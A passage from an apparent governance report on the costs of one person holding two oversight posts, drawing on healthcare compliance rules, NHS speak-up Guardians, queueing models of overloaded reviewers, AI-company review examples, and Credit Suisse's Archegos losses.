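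Grassley also asked for Mercer's findings on Redding, but Tenet's lawyers refused, citing privilege. In a letter published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Urges Tenet to Provide More Documents to Committee* (2003), he pointed out that Tenet had given a newspaper a summary of problems Mercer had found at another of its hospitals, where the blame fell on four senior doctors. Privilege belongs to the client, so a company can choose to waive it only when the findings are convenient.

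However, Tenet had already split the two posts by then. *Tenet to Cooperate With Senate Finance Committee Request* (2003), a company press release from the day Grassley's first letter arrived, mentions a new compliance chief who reported directly to a board committee. Tenet still withheld the review. The case shows why people distrust combining the posts, but also that separating them doesn't stop a company from claiming privilege.

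The inspector general has more power over companies that settle fraud cases. Many of them sign a *corporate integrity agreement*, a contract that typically lasts five years and sets out how the company must run its compliance programme. Pfizer signed one in 2009 as part of a $2.3 billion settlement over illegal marketing of several drugs, while an earlier agreement from 2004 was still in force. Under the 2009 agreement, the chief compliance officer could not "be, or be subordinate to, the General Counsel or Chief Financial Officer". The officer had to report to the chief executive and brief the board's audit committee at least quarterly, and could approach the committee at any time.

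Pfizer's general counsel oversaw compliance until losing that role under the company's $2.3 billion drug marketing settlement. Lewis Morris, the inspector general's chief counsel, said the change should remove conflicts of interest and stop company lawyers from reviewing or editing Pfizer's required reports to the government, according to the ABA Journal's *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement*. That aim is narrower and more plausible than preventing illegal marketing. Neither the settlement nor Morris's explanation shows that the old reporting line caused the offences.

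In November 2023 the inspector general extended similar advice to the whole industry in its General Compliance Program Guidance. Under the central passage, quoted in Compliance Today (2024), a compliance officer "should not lead or report to" the organisation's legal or finance department. The officer also should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. The passage does not include the 1998 exception for hospitals where separation isn't feasible.

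The guidance does allow a compliance officer to also be the chief privacy officer if the organisation provides enough resources for both jobs, according to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). Both are oversight jobs, so the main worry is workload. The objection to a lawyer as compliance officer is divided loyalty, which extra staff would not fix.

The newest agreements are stricter. The inspector general's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with the healthcare company Modern Nuclear also bars the compliance officer from being responsible for patient care, billing, coding, claims or contracting, and lets the inspector general object to any other duty that might interfere with the job. According to Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG’s New CIA Template* (2026), the board must now meet the officer every quarter without executives or company lawyers in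 the room. In the overbilling example, the ban on billing work would keep the officer from reviewing their own claims, and the private meeting would let them describe the $4 million problem to the board before counsel had influenced how it was presented.

### What binds a company and what is only advice

Corporate integrity agreements bind only the companies that sign them. In return, the inspector general agrees not to seek the company's exclusion from Medicare and other federal programmes, according to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*. Breaking an agreement can lead to exclusion. After the healthcare company Oglethorpe breached one from 2021, it and its three top executives accepted a ten-year exclusion starting in July 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements*.

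The 2023 guidance is voluntary and sets no new legal standards (Goodwin, *A Practical Look at OIG's New Compliance Guidance*, 2023), but it still influences companies that have never been in trouble. According to Marcu's 2020 law review article *One Person, Two Hats*, companies under the health department's supervision typically separate the legal and compliance posts because the inspector general's office has so often said that it expects them to. Hospitals have good reason to follow the advice, since the inspector general's office may one day investigate them.

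Other federal authorities are less prescriptive. Marcu reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both hold that no single structure suits every company. However, *Compliance Officer Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, an article by the consultancy Strategic Management Services, says the Justice Department opposes dual roles, as the inspector general does.

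The Justice Department's questionnaire for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, supports Marcu. The September 2024 edition tells prosecutors to ask where a company houses its compliance function, to whom the function reports, and whether its head has other roles, but it doesn't prescribe the answers. The questionnaire is more flexible than the inspector general's 2023 guidance, which links to it, as Ropes & Gray's *New Guidance from HHS-OIG Offers Insights for Health Care Compliance Programs* (2024) mentions.

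Federal sentencing rules also leave open who should run compliance. A convicted company can have its fine cut by up to 95% if it had an effective compliance programme, according to Marcu. The people who run the programme need adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board, but JD Supra's *Fauxtroversy* argues that nothing in these criteria stops them from being lawyers. Peter Driscoll, then head of the SEC's inspections office, said in 2020 that there was "no easy answer" to whom a compliance chief should report. But he wanted the chief to have a direct line to senior management, and criticised firms that placed the job too low to have any influence.

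Even in healthcare, no general federal rule bars a company's general counsel from also serving as its chief compliance officer. Combining the roles is a breach only if the company has signed an agreement prohibiting it.

### What surveys show about reporting to legal

Surveys give a rough idea of how common the arrangement is. Strategic Management Services, which helped run the 2020 survey, reports the three earliest figures in the table without sample sizes. Burke reports the recruiter's figures for 2024.

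| Sponsor | Year | Who was covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS inspector general and American Health Lawyers Association | 2010 | Healthcare organisations | 25% had compliance under legal counsel; 20% had the compliance officer report to counsel |
| Two compliance officers' associations | 2012 | Healthcare and other compliance staff | 15% had both functions under legal counsel |
| SAI Global, a compliance vendor | 2020 | Healthcare organisations | 15% had the compliance officer report to counsel |
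| BarkerGilmore, a recruiter | 2024 | Public companies | 53% had the compliance chief report to the general counsel |
| BarkerGilmore | 2024 | Private companies | 43% had the compliance chief report to the general counsel |

The healthcare figures come from different polls, so the apparent fall after 2010 may mean little. The gap between healthcare and public companies in general is much larger than that fall, at more than 30 percentage points. Differences between the samples could explain some of it, but a gap this large fits Marcu's view that the inspector general's advice has changed behaviour even though it is not binding.

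It is harder to tell whether reporting to legal makes compliance worse. In a 2025 survey by Corporate Compliance Insights, 27% of compliance officers who reported to legal rated that structure ineffective, more than double the rate for any other reporting line. Officers who reported to the chief executive or the board gave the best ratings. Burke's account of the survey doesn't give its sample size. The respondents were also judging their own bosses, and some may have blamed the structure for disagreements with the general counsel.

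An older survey seems to contradict this one. LRN, a company that sells ethics and compliance services, reported in 2015 that chief compliance officers who were also chief legal officers ran more effective programmes on average than independent ones. Marcu uses this finding to argue against separating the posts too quickly.

The two results are compatible because they concern different people. The officers in the 2025 survey worked under a general counsel who could overrule them, while the dual-role heads in the LRN report were general counsels themselves, with that post's rank and budget. A company could improve on the arrangement in the 2025 survey either by making the compliance chief independent of the legal department or by giving the job to the general counsel, and the surveys can't show which is better. They also don't measure whether the company finds and reports violations, which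 matters most in the overbilling case. Measuring that would take company records, like those used in a statistical study of chief legal officers who are also corporate secretaries.

### The case for one officer

Ben Heineman, formerly General Electric's general counsel, defended keeping compliance under legal in a well-known 2010 essay. He described a "lawyer-statesman" whom the chief executive trusts and who can therefore give unwelcome advice on both law and compliance. Burke replies that few general counsel outside a handful of very large companies fit this description. Donna Boehme, a compliance consultant, argued in 2012 that compliance is mostly management and controls, which lawyers don't learn in legal practice. By then Heineman had accepted that the compliance chief's job should be separate and full-time, and was arguing only that this person should report to the general counsel.

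A more practical problem with separating the functions is that colleagues may be less willing to talk to compliance officers. The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), by the law professor Michele DeStefano, draws on interviews with 70 general counsel and compliance officers at large US companies. The interviewees were not a random sample, and DeStefano uses the interviews to generate hypotheses. Several compliance officers told her that colleagues kept them at a distance. One said that "people are afraid to talk to you or invite you to the table" because compliance officers don't have to keep confidences and conversations with them aren't privileged.

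In the overbilling case, the hospital might have avoided three years of false claims if a compliance officer had attended the meeting where the clinic's manager proposed the new billing practice. A general counsel is more likely than a separate compliance officer to be in such a meeting. Dartley makes the same argument for investment firms, where a lawyer who holds both posts can raise a compliance problem before executives commit to a plan.

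People confide in a company's lawyer because the lawyer keeps secrets. A general counsel who also runs compliance therefore learns more than a separate compliance chief would, which helps prevent violations, but is less free to report them. An AI company would face the same tradeoff if its general counsel investigated the engineer's complaint about the biological-weapons exception. Staff might speak more openly, but the company could refuse to show the findings to a regulator.

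Another advantage of combining the roles is seniority. Legal chiefs almost always attend board meetings, while compliance officers often don't. DeStefano found that companies splitting the functions often promote a deputy from the legal department to run compliance, and that the chief executive may keep listening to the general counsel. The argument is strong where compliance would otherwise be a junior post, but weaker where the board insists on a senior one. The inspector general now insists on this in its settlements, requiring that the compliance officer have the stature to deal with other leaders as an equal. This requirement can secure a title and meetings with the board, but it can't make the chief executive trust the compliance officer.

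Lawyers may also make compliance feel more urgent. DeStefano cites research by Robert Rosen, Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann, who found that companies with a lawyer in charge of compliance felt more closely watched by regulators and were more afraid of breaking the rules. The researchers also found that lawyers were worse than other professionals at building programmes that prevent violations. This supports having a lawyer supervise compliance while someone else runs it, which differs from giving one person both jobs.

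The two sides disagree most sharply about privilege. Dartley argues that a lawyer who runs compliance can protect an inquiry from its first day, so staff can discuss a possible violation candidly. DeStefano thinks combining the roles could weaken that protection. US courts protect a conversation if its main purpose was legal advice, and a judge may decide that a general counsel who also ran compliance was doing compliance work. The legal purpose is easier to prove when a separate compliance officer asks the general counsel what the law requires, so separation could let a company keep more information secret. Many government settlements also let the compliance officer consult lawyers outside the compliance department without giving up privilege.

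Both arguments are plausible, and neither author counts court decisions. Combining the posts probably lets a company claim privilege more often but makes each claim weaker. Candour isn't a strong reason for combining them, because a separate compliance officer can still bring in a lawyer when a question is really about the law. Separation adds someone who can examine the clinic's claims as routine compliance work, write down the result and take it to the board without needing a lawyer's permission. The company could still try to keep the report from outsiders, as Tenet did with Mercer's.

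Cost is the simplest argument for combining the posts, and it often decides the matter for small organisations. Dartley points out that many investment managers can't afford both a general counsel and a compliance chief, and that the better choice depends on the business. A hedge fund managing $300 million faces compliance questions every day through its trading but legal questions less often, so one person could reasonably cover both. A private equity fund of the same size has more legal work, on contracts and acquisitions, and may need two people. Appointing one person still leaves the conflict of loyalty, and Dartley adds that the person must have enough time to do both jobs well.

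## Time and expertise when one person holds two posts

A data protection officer can pass the X-FAB test for conflicts of interest and still do the job badly because they have too little time for it. Lack of time was one reason for the Italian fine in 2024. Shortages of time and skill can weaken oversight even when the holder is honest and the two posts have no opposing interests.

### A queue with one reviewer

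Take an AI company where one person reviews every proposed change to the safeguards on its models. Six proposals arrive in an average week, at random times, and the reviewer could finish ten a week if they did nothing else. They handle one proposal at a time, some reviews take much longer than others, and nobody withdraws a proposal. Under the standard assumptions about this randomness, the average time from submitting a proposal to getting an answer, including the review itself, is:

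average time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can handle ten cases a week and six arrive, the average case takes a quarter of a week, or a little over one working day. If the company also makes the reviewer its privacy manager, and that job takes 30% of their time, capacity falls to seven cases a week and the average time rises to a full week.

| Share of time taken by the second post | Reviews possible per week | Average time to an answer | Average number of unfinished proposals |
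|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.25 weeks | 1.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.5 weeks | 3 |
| 30% | 7 | 1 week | 6 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 2 weeks | 12 |
| 40% | 6 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

How long reviews wait depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, and a second post takes its time entirely from that capacity. A full-time reviewer can do four more reviews a week than the company needs. A second post that takes 30% of the reviewer's time uses up three of those four, so clearing the backlog from a busy spell takes about four times as long.

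A reviewer who spends 40% of their time on reviews can complete at most six a week. Even if an average of six proposals arrive each week, the backlog will keep growing on average, because the reviewer can't save unused hours from quiet weeks for busy ones and has no spare capacity to catch up.

The formula may exaggerate the delay because it assumes that review times vary a lot. If every review took the same time, giving 30% of the reviewer's time to the second post would still more than triple the average delay, from 0.18 to 0.57 of a week. However, the formula also assumes the reviewer works slightly more slowly all week. If the reviewer instead stops reviewing for a month to prepare for a privacy inspection, some proposals will wait much longer.

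Experience in one post may speed up work in the other, as defenders of combined posts might argue, but the gain would have to be large to make up for the lost time. In the example, if the second post takes 30% of the reviewer's time, each review has to become 30% shorter just to restore the original capacity. If reviews became only 15% shorter, the average wait would be a little under half a week, nearly twice as long as before.

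In practice, reviewers rarely let a queue grow indefinitely. They work late, take time from their other post, rush reviews, skip tasks or discourage submissions. The backlog then shrinks, and a company that tracks only waiting times may conclude that the combined post works well.

### Compliance chiefs with too many duties

In November 2020, SEC examiners published a risk alert about compliance programmes at investment advisers. They accepted that a compliance chief may hold several roles, but they had found some with numerous other professional duties, at the same adviser or at outside firms, who did not seem to devote enough time to compliance. Some lacked the time to do the job, or even to learn the law they were supposed to apply. Other advisers had grown without hiring more compliance staff, which has the same effect as adding a second post, because the same staff have more work to do.

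The alert didn't count these cases, and examiners don't choose firms at random, so the alert shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. About 60% of advisers' compliance chiefs hold another post, so even a low failure rate would affect many firms.

### Guardians in the English health service

The best evidence on time comes from hospitals. The trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS) have each had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian since 2016. Staff can take a concern to the Guardian if they doubt their manager will deal with it. The Guardian makes sure someone responds, and is also supposed to find out what stops people from speaking up. Each trust could decide how much time to give the post.

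Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*, interviewed 87 Guardians in hospital and mental health trusts. Of these, 59 held the post alongside another job, such as physiotherapist or nurse specialist. Forty-four had a day a week or less for it, and only 11 worked as Guardians full time. A newly appointed director of nursing learned on her second day that she was the Guardian. Senior managers told another Guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the real number was very different.

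Many Guardians made up the time by working unpaid hours or taking time from their main job. One who had half a day a week said that their clinical work became a lower priority and the rest of the team had to cover it. Another, with a day a week, was resigning as Guardian because clinical work had to come first. A third told the researchers, "I end up doing two jobs badly". A trust that counts only the Guardian's allotted hours will underestimate the time the post takes and overlook its effect on patients and colleagues.

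When Guardians ran out of time, they still tried to respond to the people who came to them, but they stopped visiting teams, comparing concerns with other data and looking for patterns across cases. These tasks are easy to postpone because nobody is waiting for the result, but they might reveal a problem before anyone complains.

Some Guardians deliberately kept a low profile because they couldn't have handled more cases. One with no allotted time had made "no effort to advertise the role", so the trust would have seen few concerns and no backlog. An AI company that receives few complaints from its engineers should consider whether the person who handles them has time for more.

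### How much protected time helps

Jones and colleagues also asked Guardians whether they could meet the requirements of the role in the time they had. Of those with a day a week or less, 24 of 44 said they fully or mostly could, as did 16 of 28 with two or three days and 12 of 15 with four or five. More time seems to help, but the groups are small and the improvement appears only near full time. Jones and colleagues warned that self-assessments are biased and that some Guardians may have been reluctant to admit failure. Guardians may also have judged themselves against different standards. One with two days a week counted as mostly meeting the requirements despite having no time to walk around the trust or raise awareness of the role.

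A larger survey, the National Guardian's Office's *2023 FTSU Guardian Survey* (2023), compared Guardians with and without protected time, meaning hours that the employer sets aside for the role. The Office, which then trained and supported Guardians, invited 950 of them and 368 responded, according to its *FTSUG Survey 2023 Press Release* (2023). Two-thirds of respondents held another role, down from 88% in 2018. Thirty per cent had no protected time, and another 23% had a day a week or less.

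The most useful comparison covers Guardians who were the only one in their organisation:

| Sole Guardians | With some protected time | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Had enough time for the role | 76% | 50% |
| Confident of meeting workers' needs | 66% | 45% |
| Said leaders had justified the amount of time given | 51% | 13% |

The differences are large, but protected time may not explain all of them, because an employer that sets hours aside probably supports its Guardian in other ways too. The last row gives some support for this, since leaders were far more likely to have worked out how much time the job needed where the Guardian had protected time.

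Half of the sole Guardians without protected time still said they had enough time. Some probably work in small organisations where the job is light. One respondent from a very small organisation had two days a month and called this more than enough. The office found that Guardians at organisations that reported no cases all year had at most a day a week. These organisations may have needed no more, or staff may have had nobody visible to approach. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations, but the Guardians who avoided publicity show that the second is sometimes correct.

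One trust, Hampshire Hospitals, appointed its first full-time Guardian in April 2024, and the number of concerns then rose by 56%, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The trust also rewrote its policy, trained volunteers and ran a month of publicity, so the extra hours can't explain the whole increase. Still, most of those activities need someone with the time to organise them.

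Trusts seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since more of them are appointing full-time Guardians, according to the office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025). But *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025), which summarises the office's 2025 survey, reports that many Guardians still lacked enough protected time to meet workers and manage their cases. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) describes 184 support calls from Guardians over the following year. In 37% of them, the caller wanted help with the role itself, often because of weak support from leaders or too little protected time.

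### Adding AI governance to a full job

Privacy staff face similar pressure. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) reports that over 80% of privacy professionals had received an additional responsibility beside their privacy work. In a later survey by the same professional association, the IAPP, 36% of respondents had AI duties, and 98% of those also did privacy work, according to *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by the vendor Captain Compliance.

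Privacy teams seem to be shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for technology audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy staff and found a median team size of five, down from eight a year earlier. The two samples may differ, so the true fall could be smaller. In the same survey, 65% said their job was more stressful than five years ago. The most common source of stress was the rapid evolution of technology, which 71% named, up from 63% the year before. If a five-person team spends one person's worth of time on AI governance, it has 20% less time for privacy work.

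Nine in ten respondents to the 2024 survey were nonetheless at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy governance, the IAPP reports. But respondents often ran the programmes they were rating, and an overloaded team might keep its privacy work in order by neglecting the newer AI work. None of these surveys measured whether AI reviews were late, rushed or missing, so they are stronger evidence of a heavy workload than of harm.

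Some US federal agencies gave AI oversight to executives who already held demanding posts. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer to coordinate their use of AI, promote it and manage its risks. An agency could choose an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. The Department of Homeland Security chose its chief information officer, NASA its chief data officer and the Department of Veterans Affairs its chief technology officer. A replacement memo in April 2025 kept the post, but the Trump administration wanted the officers to do more to promote AI.

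These officials bring authority, staff, budgets and relationships with other executives that a newcomer would lack, but they have little spare time. The chief information officer at Homeland Security, for example, is already responsible for the computer systems of a department with more than 200,000 employees. Under both memos, a chief AI officer can exempt a particular AI system from required safeguards after a written assessment of its risks. A busy official may sign the assessment their staff prepared without reading it closely. The post also combines promoting AI with managing its risks, which the EFDPO regards as a conflict of interest.

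### Reviewers who can't judge the work

More hours don't help a reviewer who doesn't understand what they are reviewing. Suppose the AI company's privacy manager, a capable lawyer, also has to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Testers ask the model 100 questions about laboratory work that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the company's rule, the model needs stronger safeguards if it answers at least half correctly. It gets 38 right, and the testers report a pass.

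The lawyer can check that the test took place before the release, that the right people signed the report and that the score of 38 is below the limit of 50. A specialist would also ask how the testers treated questions the model refused to answer. If it refused 30 and the testers counted those as wrong answers, it got 54% of the 70 questions it answered right, which is above the limit. The refused questions may have been harder, so 54% may not be correct either. But someone who finds a way round the refusals might get answers to those questions, so the specialist would ask for a new test with the refusals switched off.

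In technical work, a lack of expertise is probably more dangerous than a lack of time because it is harder to notice. Overloaded reviewers eventually give late answers or become tired, which someone may see. A lawyer who reviews in an hour what takes a specialist a week will have a shorter queue, and the prompt approvals look like efficiency. The surveys of overloaded staff cover lack of expertise much less than lack of time.

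Shortages of time and expertise also make each other worse. The SEC's examiners found compliance chiefs who were too busy to learn the law, and an official who takes on AI safety as a second job has to learn a faster-changing subject in fewer hours. Hiring a specialist instead is difficult. *At a glance* (Sentinella, Casovan and Jones, 2025) lists a shortage of qualified people among the main challenges for AI governance.

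### When combining posts pools knowledge

Scarce knowledge can also be a reason to combine posts. One NHS Guardian also advised the trust on equality, and so received incident reports and bullying complaints that a Guardian might not otherwise see. Comparing information from the two posts helped to identify departments with problems. Other Guardians found that clinical experience gave them credibility when a concern was about patient care. Seniority helped one Guardian get answers from managers who ignored junior Guardians, but some staff thought this person too senior to approach.

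These benefits come from one person knowing two related subjects. A company can get a different benefit by merging two teams and keeping all the staff. Suppose one reviewer handles privacy and another handles AI safeguards, and each receives six proposals a week and can review ten. A proposal then takes an average of a quarter of a week to get through either queue. If both reviewers learn both subjects and share a single queue, the average falls to about 0.16 of a week, because neither is idle while the other has proposals waiting.

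That result assumes the reviewers are as fast at the unfamiliar work as at their own. If switching between subjects cut each reviewer's capacity from ten proposals a week to eight, the average would be about 0.29 of a week, and separate queues would have been better. If the company merged the queues and kept only one reviewer to save a salary, that reviewer would receive 12 proposals a week and have time for at most ten.

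Combining two posts works best when their subjects overlap. Someone who has spent years assessing how a company's software uses personal data already knows how to question engineers, document a risk and follow up on promised fixes. Much of this carries over to reviewing an AI system that screens job applicants, but it helps little with testing a model for biological-weapons risks, where the difficult question is whether the testers have found out what the model can do.

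A manager who lacks the knowledge to judge a test can rely on a specialist, as heads of large departments often do. This works if the manager can tell when to ask for help and the specialist is free to disagree with the team under review. At an AI company, the few people who understand a test well enough to criticise it may have designed it. A lawyer holding both posts would then have to accept their word, and the review would provide no second opinion. An outside expert or an employee from another research team could provide one. The lawyer could still hold both posts if someone qualified decided whether the test was good enough.

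## Routes to the board: risk and compliance under one officer in banks

A reviewer with enough time and knowledge can find a problem but still fail to stop it because the warning reaches only the next manager. Putting two oversight functions under one officer usually removes an escalation route. Banks are a good place to study the effect because their supervisors have written rules on which control posts one person may hold. Banking also has a prominent example in Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, which lost $5.5 billion on one client in 2021, less than a year after it put risk and compliance under a single executive.

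### Two officers behind one boss

Suppose a company has a serious problem that its board should hear about. A risk officer notices it and raises it with probability *p* = 0.6. The officer reports to an executive who is in a hurry to launch a product and stops a warning with probability *s* = 0.3. The problem reaches the board only if the officer speaks up and the executive passes it on:

*p* × (1 − *s*) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

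If the company adds a compliance officer who is just as alert and reports to the same executive, the chance that both officers miss the problem is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one of them raises it 84% of the time. The executive passes on 70% of the problems raised, so the board hears about 0.84 × 0.7, or about 59%, of all problems. If the company instead keeps one officer who reports directly to the board, the figure is 60%.

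| | Through a shared boss | With a direct line to the board |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 42% | 60% |
| Two officers | 59% | 84% |

So a direct line for one officer is worth about as much as a second officer behind the same boss, and it costs much less than a salary. The probabilities are invented, and the comparison depends on them. The direct line is better whenever *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*), which is 29% here. If officers raise 90% of problems, the threshold falls to 9%. If they raise only 30%, it rises to 41%. A second officer therefore helps more when officers overlook a lot, and a direct line helps more when they are vigilant but their boss is impatient.

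In this model, when a company merges two independent departments under one chief, the share of real problems that reach the board falls from 84% to 59%. Staff in both teams still look for problems, but the chief decides what the board hears. The chief's own access to the board doesn't help a compliance analyst whose warning the chief has rejected. The size of the drop depends heavily on the chief. A chief with no launch to protect might stop only 10% of real problems, in which case 76% would reach the board.

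The model assumes the boss makes one decision about each problem, however many people raise it. If the boss judged each warning separately, and might accept from compliance a warning they had rejected from risk, two officers would get through 66% of the time. The true figure is probably between 59% and 66%, since a second warning may make a boss reconsider but often sounds like a repeat of the first.

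A bigger assumption is that the officers miss problems independently, which is false if they read the same report from the same testing team. Suppose a problem appears in the report 75% of the time, and an officer who reads about it raises it 80% of the time. Each officer alone still raises 60% of problems. With two officers, however, the share of problems that reach the board falls from 84% to 72% with direct lines, and from 59% to 50% through a shared boss. In the extreme case, a problem appears in the report 60% of the time and every officer who reads about it raises it, so the second officer adds nothing.

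Large organisations put several managers between an analyst and the board. If four managers in turn each stop 30% of the warnings they receive, only about 24% of the analyst's warnings reach the board.

The model leaves out false alarms, which are the main argument for having a boss screen what officers send to the board. If officers raise ten false alarms for every real problem, a boss who stops 90% of the false ones and 30% of the real ones saves the board a lot of reading. A board that receives every alarm may overlook the real problems, and something close to this happened with one page of Credit Suisse's board papers.

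### What banking rules allow

Supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) gave detailed guidance on the roles of business units, risk managers and auditors. Under the current wording, in the *Corporate governance* (2026) chapter of the committee's consolidated guidelines, a chief risk officer should not "in principle" also run operations, finance, internal audit or another senior function. The chief risk officer may not run any business line or revenue-earning function.

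The same chapter bars the heads of compliance and internal audit from dual-hatting. The ban predates the Credit Suisse merger, since the Basel Committee's *Principle 10* (2015) already contained it in the passage on internal audit. Read literally, these rules prohibit a combined chief risk and compliance officer at a large bank, although "in principle" leaves some room for exceptions.

The committee also says the risk chief should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and be able to meet them without executives present. The board should approve any dismissal, and the bank should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. In the model's terms, a direct line reduces *s* to zero, and protection from dismissal should raise *p*, because an officer who fears for their job is less likely to speak up.

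The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines that national supervisors in the European Union apply. Its *Final Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2017) allow a bank to combine risk management with compliance if its size and complexity justify this, but not to combine internal audit with either. The EBA kept this rule when it revised the guidelines in 2021.

The European rule is looser than Basel's on combining risk and compliance, probably because this creates less self-review than combining either with audit. Auditors have to assess both functions, while risk managers and compliance officers mostly watch the business and don't audit each other. A bank that combines risk and compliance loses a second route to the board and a second opinion, though a small bank may reasonably decide that it can't afford either.

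Both sets of rules allow small banks more flexibility. The Basel Committee expects large, complex and internationally active banks to have a risk chief. Whether other banks need one depends on local rules and their level of risk. If a smaller bank can't avoid combining posts, the roles should be compatible and should not weaken checks and balances. The committee's example is a risk chief who also leads on one area of risk. Even small banks should have more than one person take key management decisions, much as privacy regulators let a deputy handle an officer's conflicted cases. Credit Suisse, with about 49,000 employees in some 50 countries, could not have relied on the allowances for small banks.

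A newer European proposal would require banks to document the role of each board member, senior manager and head of a key function, and to map who does what, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (2025), a law firm's summary. Such a map would have been useful at Credit Suisse, where two executives shared a business and each believed the other was in charge of part of it.

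### How Credit Suisse became exposed to Archegos

In mid-2020 Credit Suisse merged its risk and compliance departments under Lara Warner, who was already the group's risk chief. Archegos Capital Management, a client of the investment bank, defaulted in March 2021. In April Warner left and the bank split the job into two posts again. The details of the case mostly suggest that the bank missed the risk for reasons other than the merger, despite the timing.

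Those details come from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote for a special committee of the bank's board. The investigators held more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records. The bank accepted the findings in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021).

Archegos managed the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, whose previous firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Archegos bet on shares mainly through swaps, in which a bank paid it any rise in a share's price and it paid the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank usually bought the shares itself to cover what it might owe. If Archegos stopped paying after a fall, the bank would have to sell those shares at a loss.

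The bank took a deposit, called initial margin. A deposit of $20 on $100 of shares covers the bank if the price falls by up to 20% between the client's default and the bank's sale of the shares. In 2019 Archegos asked for cheaper terms, and Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit on its swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars for the life of the swap, typically two years. If $100 of shares doubled in value, the original $7.50 covered a fall of less than 4%.

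The cut had a rationale in 2019, when most of the swaps were bets on falling prices and offset shares that Archegos held through another part of the bank. In 2020 Archegos switched to bets on rising prices, but the bank kept the old terms. The bank could demand a bigger deposit at three days' notice, but the business side saw this as a "nuclear" option that could lose the client. Archegos brought in about $16 million of revenue in 2020, less than a third of one percent of the bank's eventual loss.

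Two teams watched the Archegos account. A first-line risk team inside the trading business set deposits and dealt with the client, while the second-line credit risk department, which was independent of the business, set limits. One limit allowed an estimated loss of up to $20 million if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the most extreme 5% of outcomes. The estimate was about $203 million by April 2020 and $528 million by late August. Another limit capped the loss in a simulated market crash at $250 million. The simulated loss reached $828 million in July, and Archegos stayed above the limit almost every week until it defaulted.

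### Where the warnings stopped

Staff noticed the danger early and warned about it. Paul, Weiss found that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous" and traced what happened to each warning.

| Date | Who raised the problem | Who heard it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2020 | Credit analyst covering Archegos | The analyst's supervisor | Both agreed that the trading business was doing too little, and the credit team asked it for progress |
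| September 29, 2020 | Credit risk department | Committee of senior investment bank executives | No deadline for fixing the breaches |
| February 9, 2021 | Credit risk's director for hedge funds | Head of the business's risk team | The director wanted about $1 billion more in deposits; the bank got $500 million |
| February 18, 2021 | Analyst on the business's risk team | Head of that team | The head did not pass on a warning that all of Archegos's lenders might sell at once |
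| February 19, 2021 | Credit analyst | Supervisors in credit risk | They sent the case back to the committee, but nobody there raised the danger from other lenders |
| March 8, 2021 | Credit risk department | The same committee | A plan to increase deposits within weeks, with a fallback request for $250 million |
| March 24, 2021 | Archegos, which could not meet the next day's payments | Chief executive of the investment bank; group risk chief | Neither recalled having heard of Archegos before |

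The warnings stopped at the committee. Credit Suisse had set it up in 2020 after another hedge fund, Malachite, cost the bank $214 million. Its task was to review clients that brought in little money for the risk they posed. The investment bank's risk chief co-chaired it, and the head of the equities business was a member. Both attended its two discussions of Archegos, but neither reported them to their superior, who in the risk chief's case was Warner.

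The committee could formally escalate a case to the chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief credit officer, but only if its members disagreed about it. In September the head of the business's risk team told the committee that the two teams had already agreed on how to reduce the risk, so the members had no dispute to refer. Members told the investigators that discussions were "collegial" and that they focused mainly on clients from their own part of the bank. Escalation ended with the committee, although its purpose was to oversee this kind of client.

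A separate rule required the investment bank's risk chief to approve breaches of the crash limit above $125 million, and the chief credit officer to approve those above $1 billion. At the end of January 2021 the simulated loss was $1.46 billion, $1.21 billion over the limit. In early February the credit department doubled the limit to $500 million, which cut the excess to $960 million. If the bank measured a breach by the amount over the limit, the breach no longer needed the chief credit officer's approval after this change.

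In the model, a boss either passes a warning on or stops it, but at Credit Suisse the warnings also grew weaker as they moved up. In September the analyst wrote that the business's risk team "is run by a salesperson learning the role". In February the analyst's supervisor wrote to several senior risk officers, including the investment bank's risk chief, that Archegos needed to post more money immediately. But he added that he had no "acute counterparty concerns", which a busy reader could take as permission to wait.

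The credit department had also started to argue on the client's behalf. In October 2020 it asked for a higher temporary limit for Archegos, partly because a sudden demand for more money might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". An officer who accepts the business's reasons for a breach stops thinking of it as a problem to raise, so *p* falls even if nobody tells the officer to keep quiet.

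Archegos appeared in the board's papers for December 2020, on page 47 of the appendices to a risk report. It was on a crowded slide with many other clients, and the minutes record no discussion of it. Archegos also appeared dozens of times in the papers of lower committees, usually with figures four to six weeks old.

### Shared data and double posts below the top

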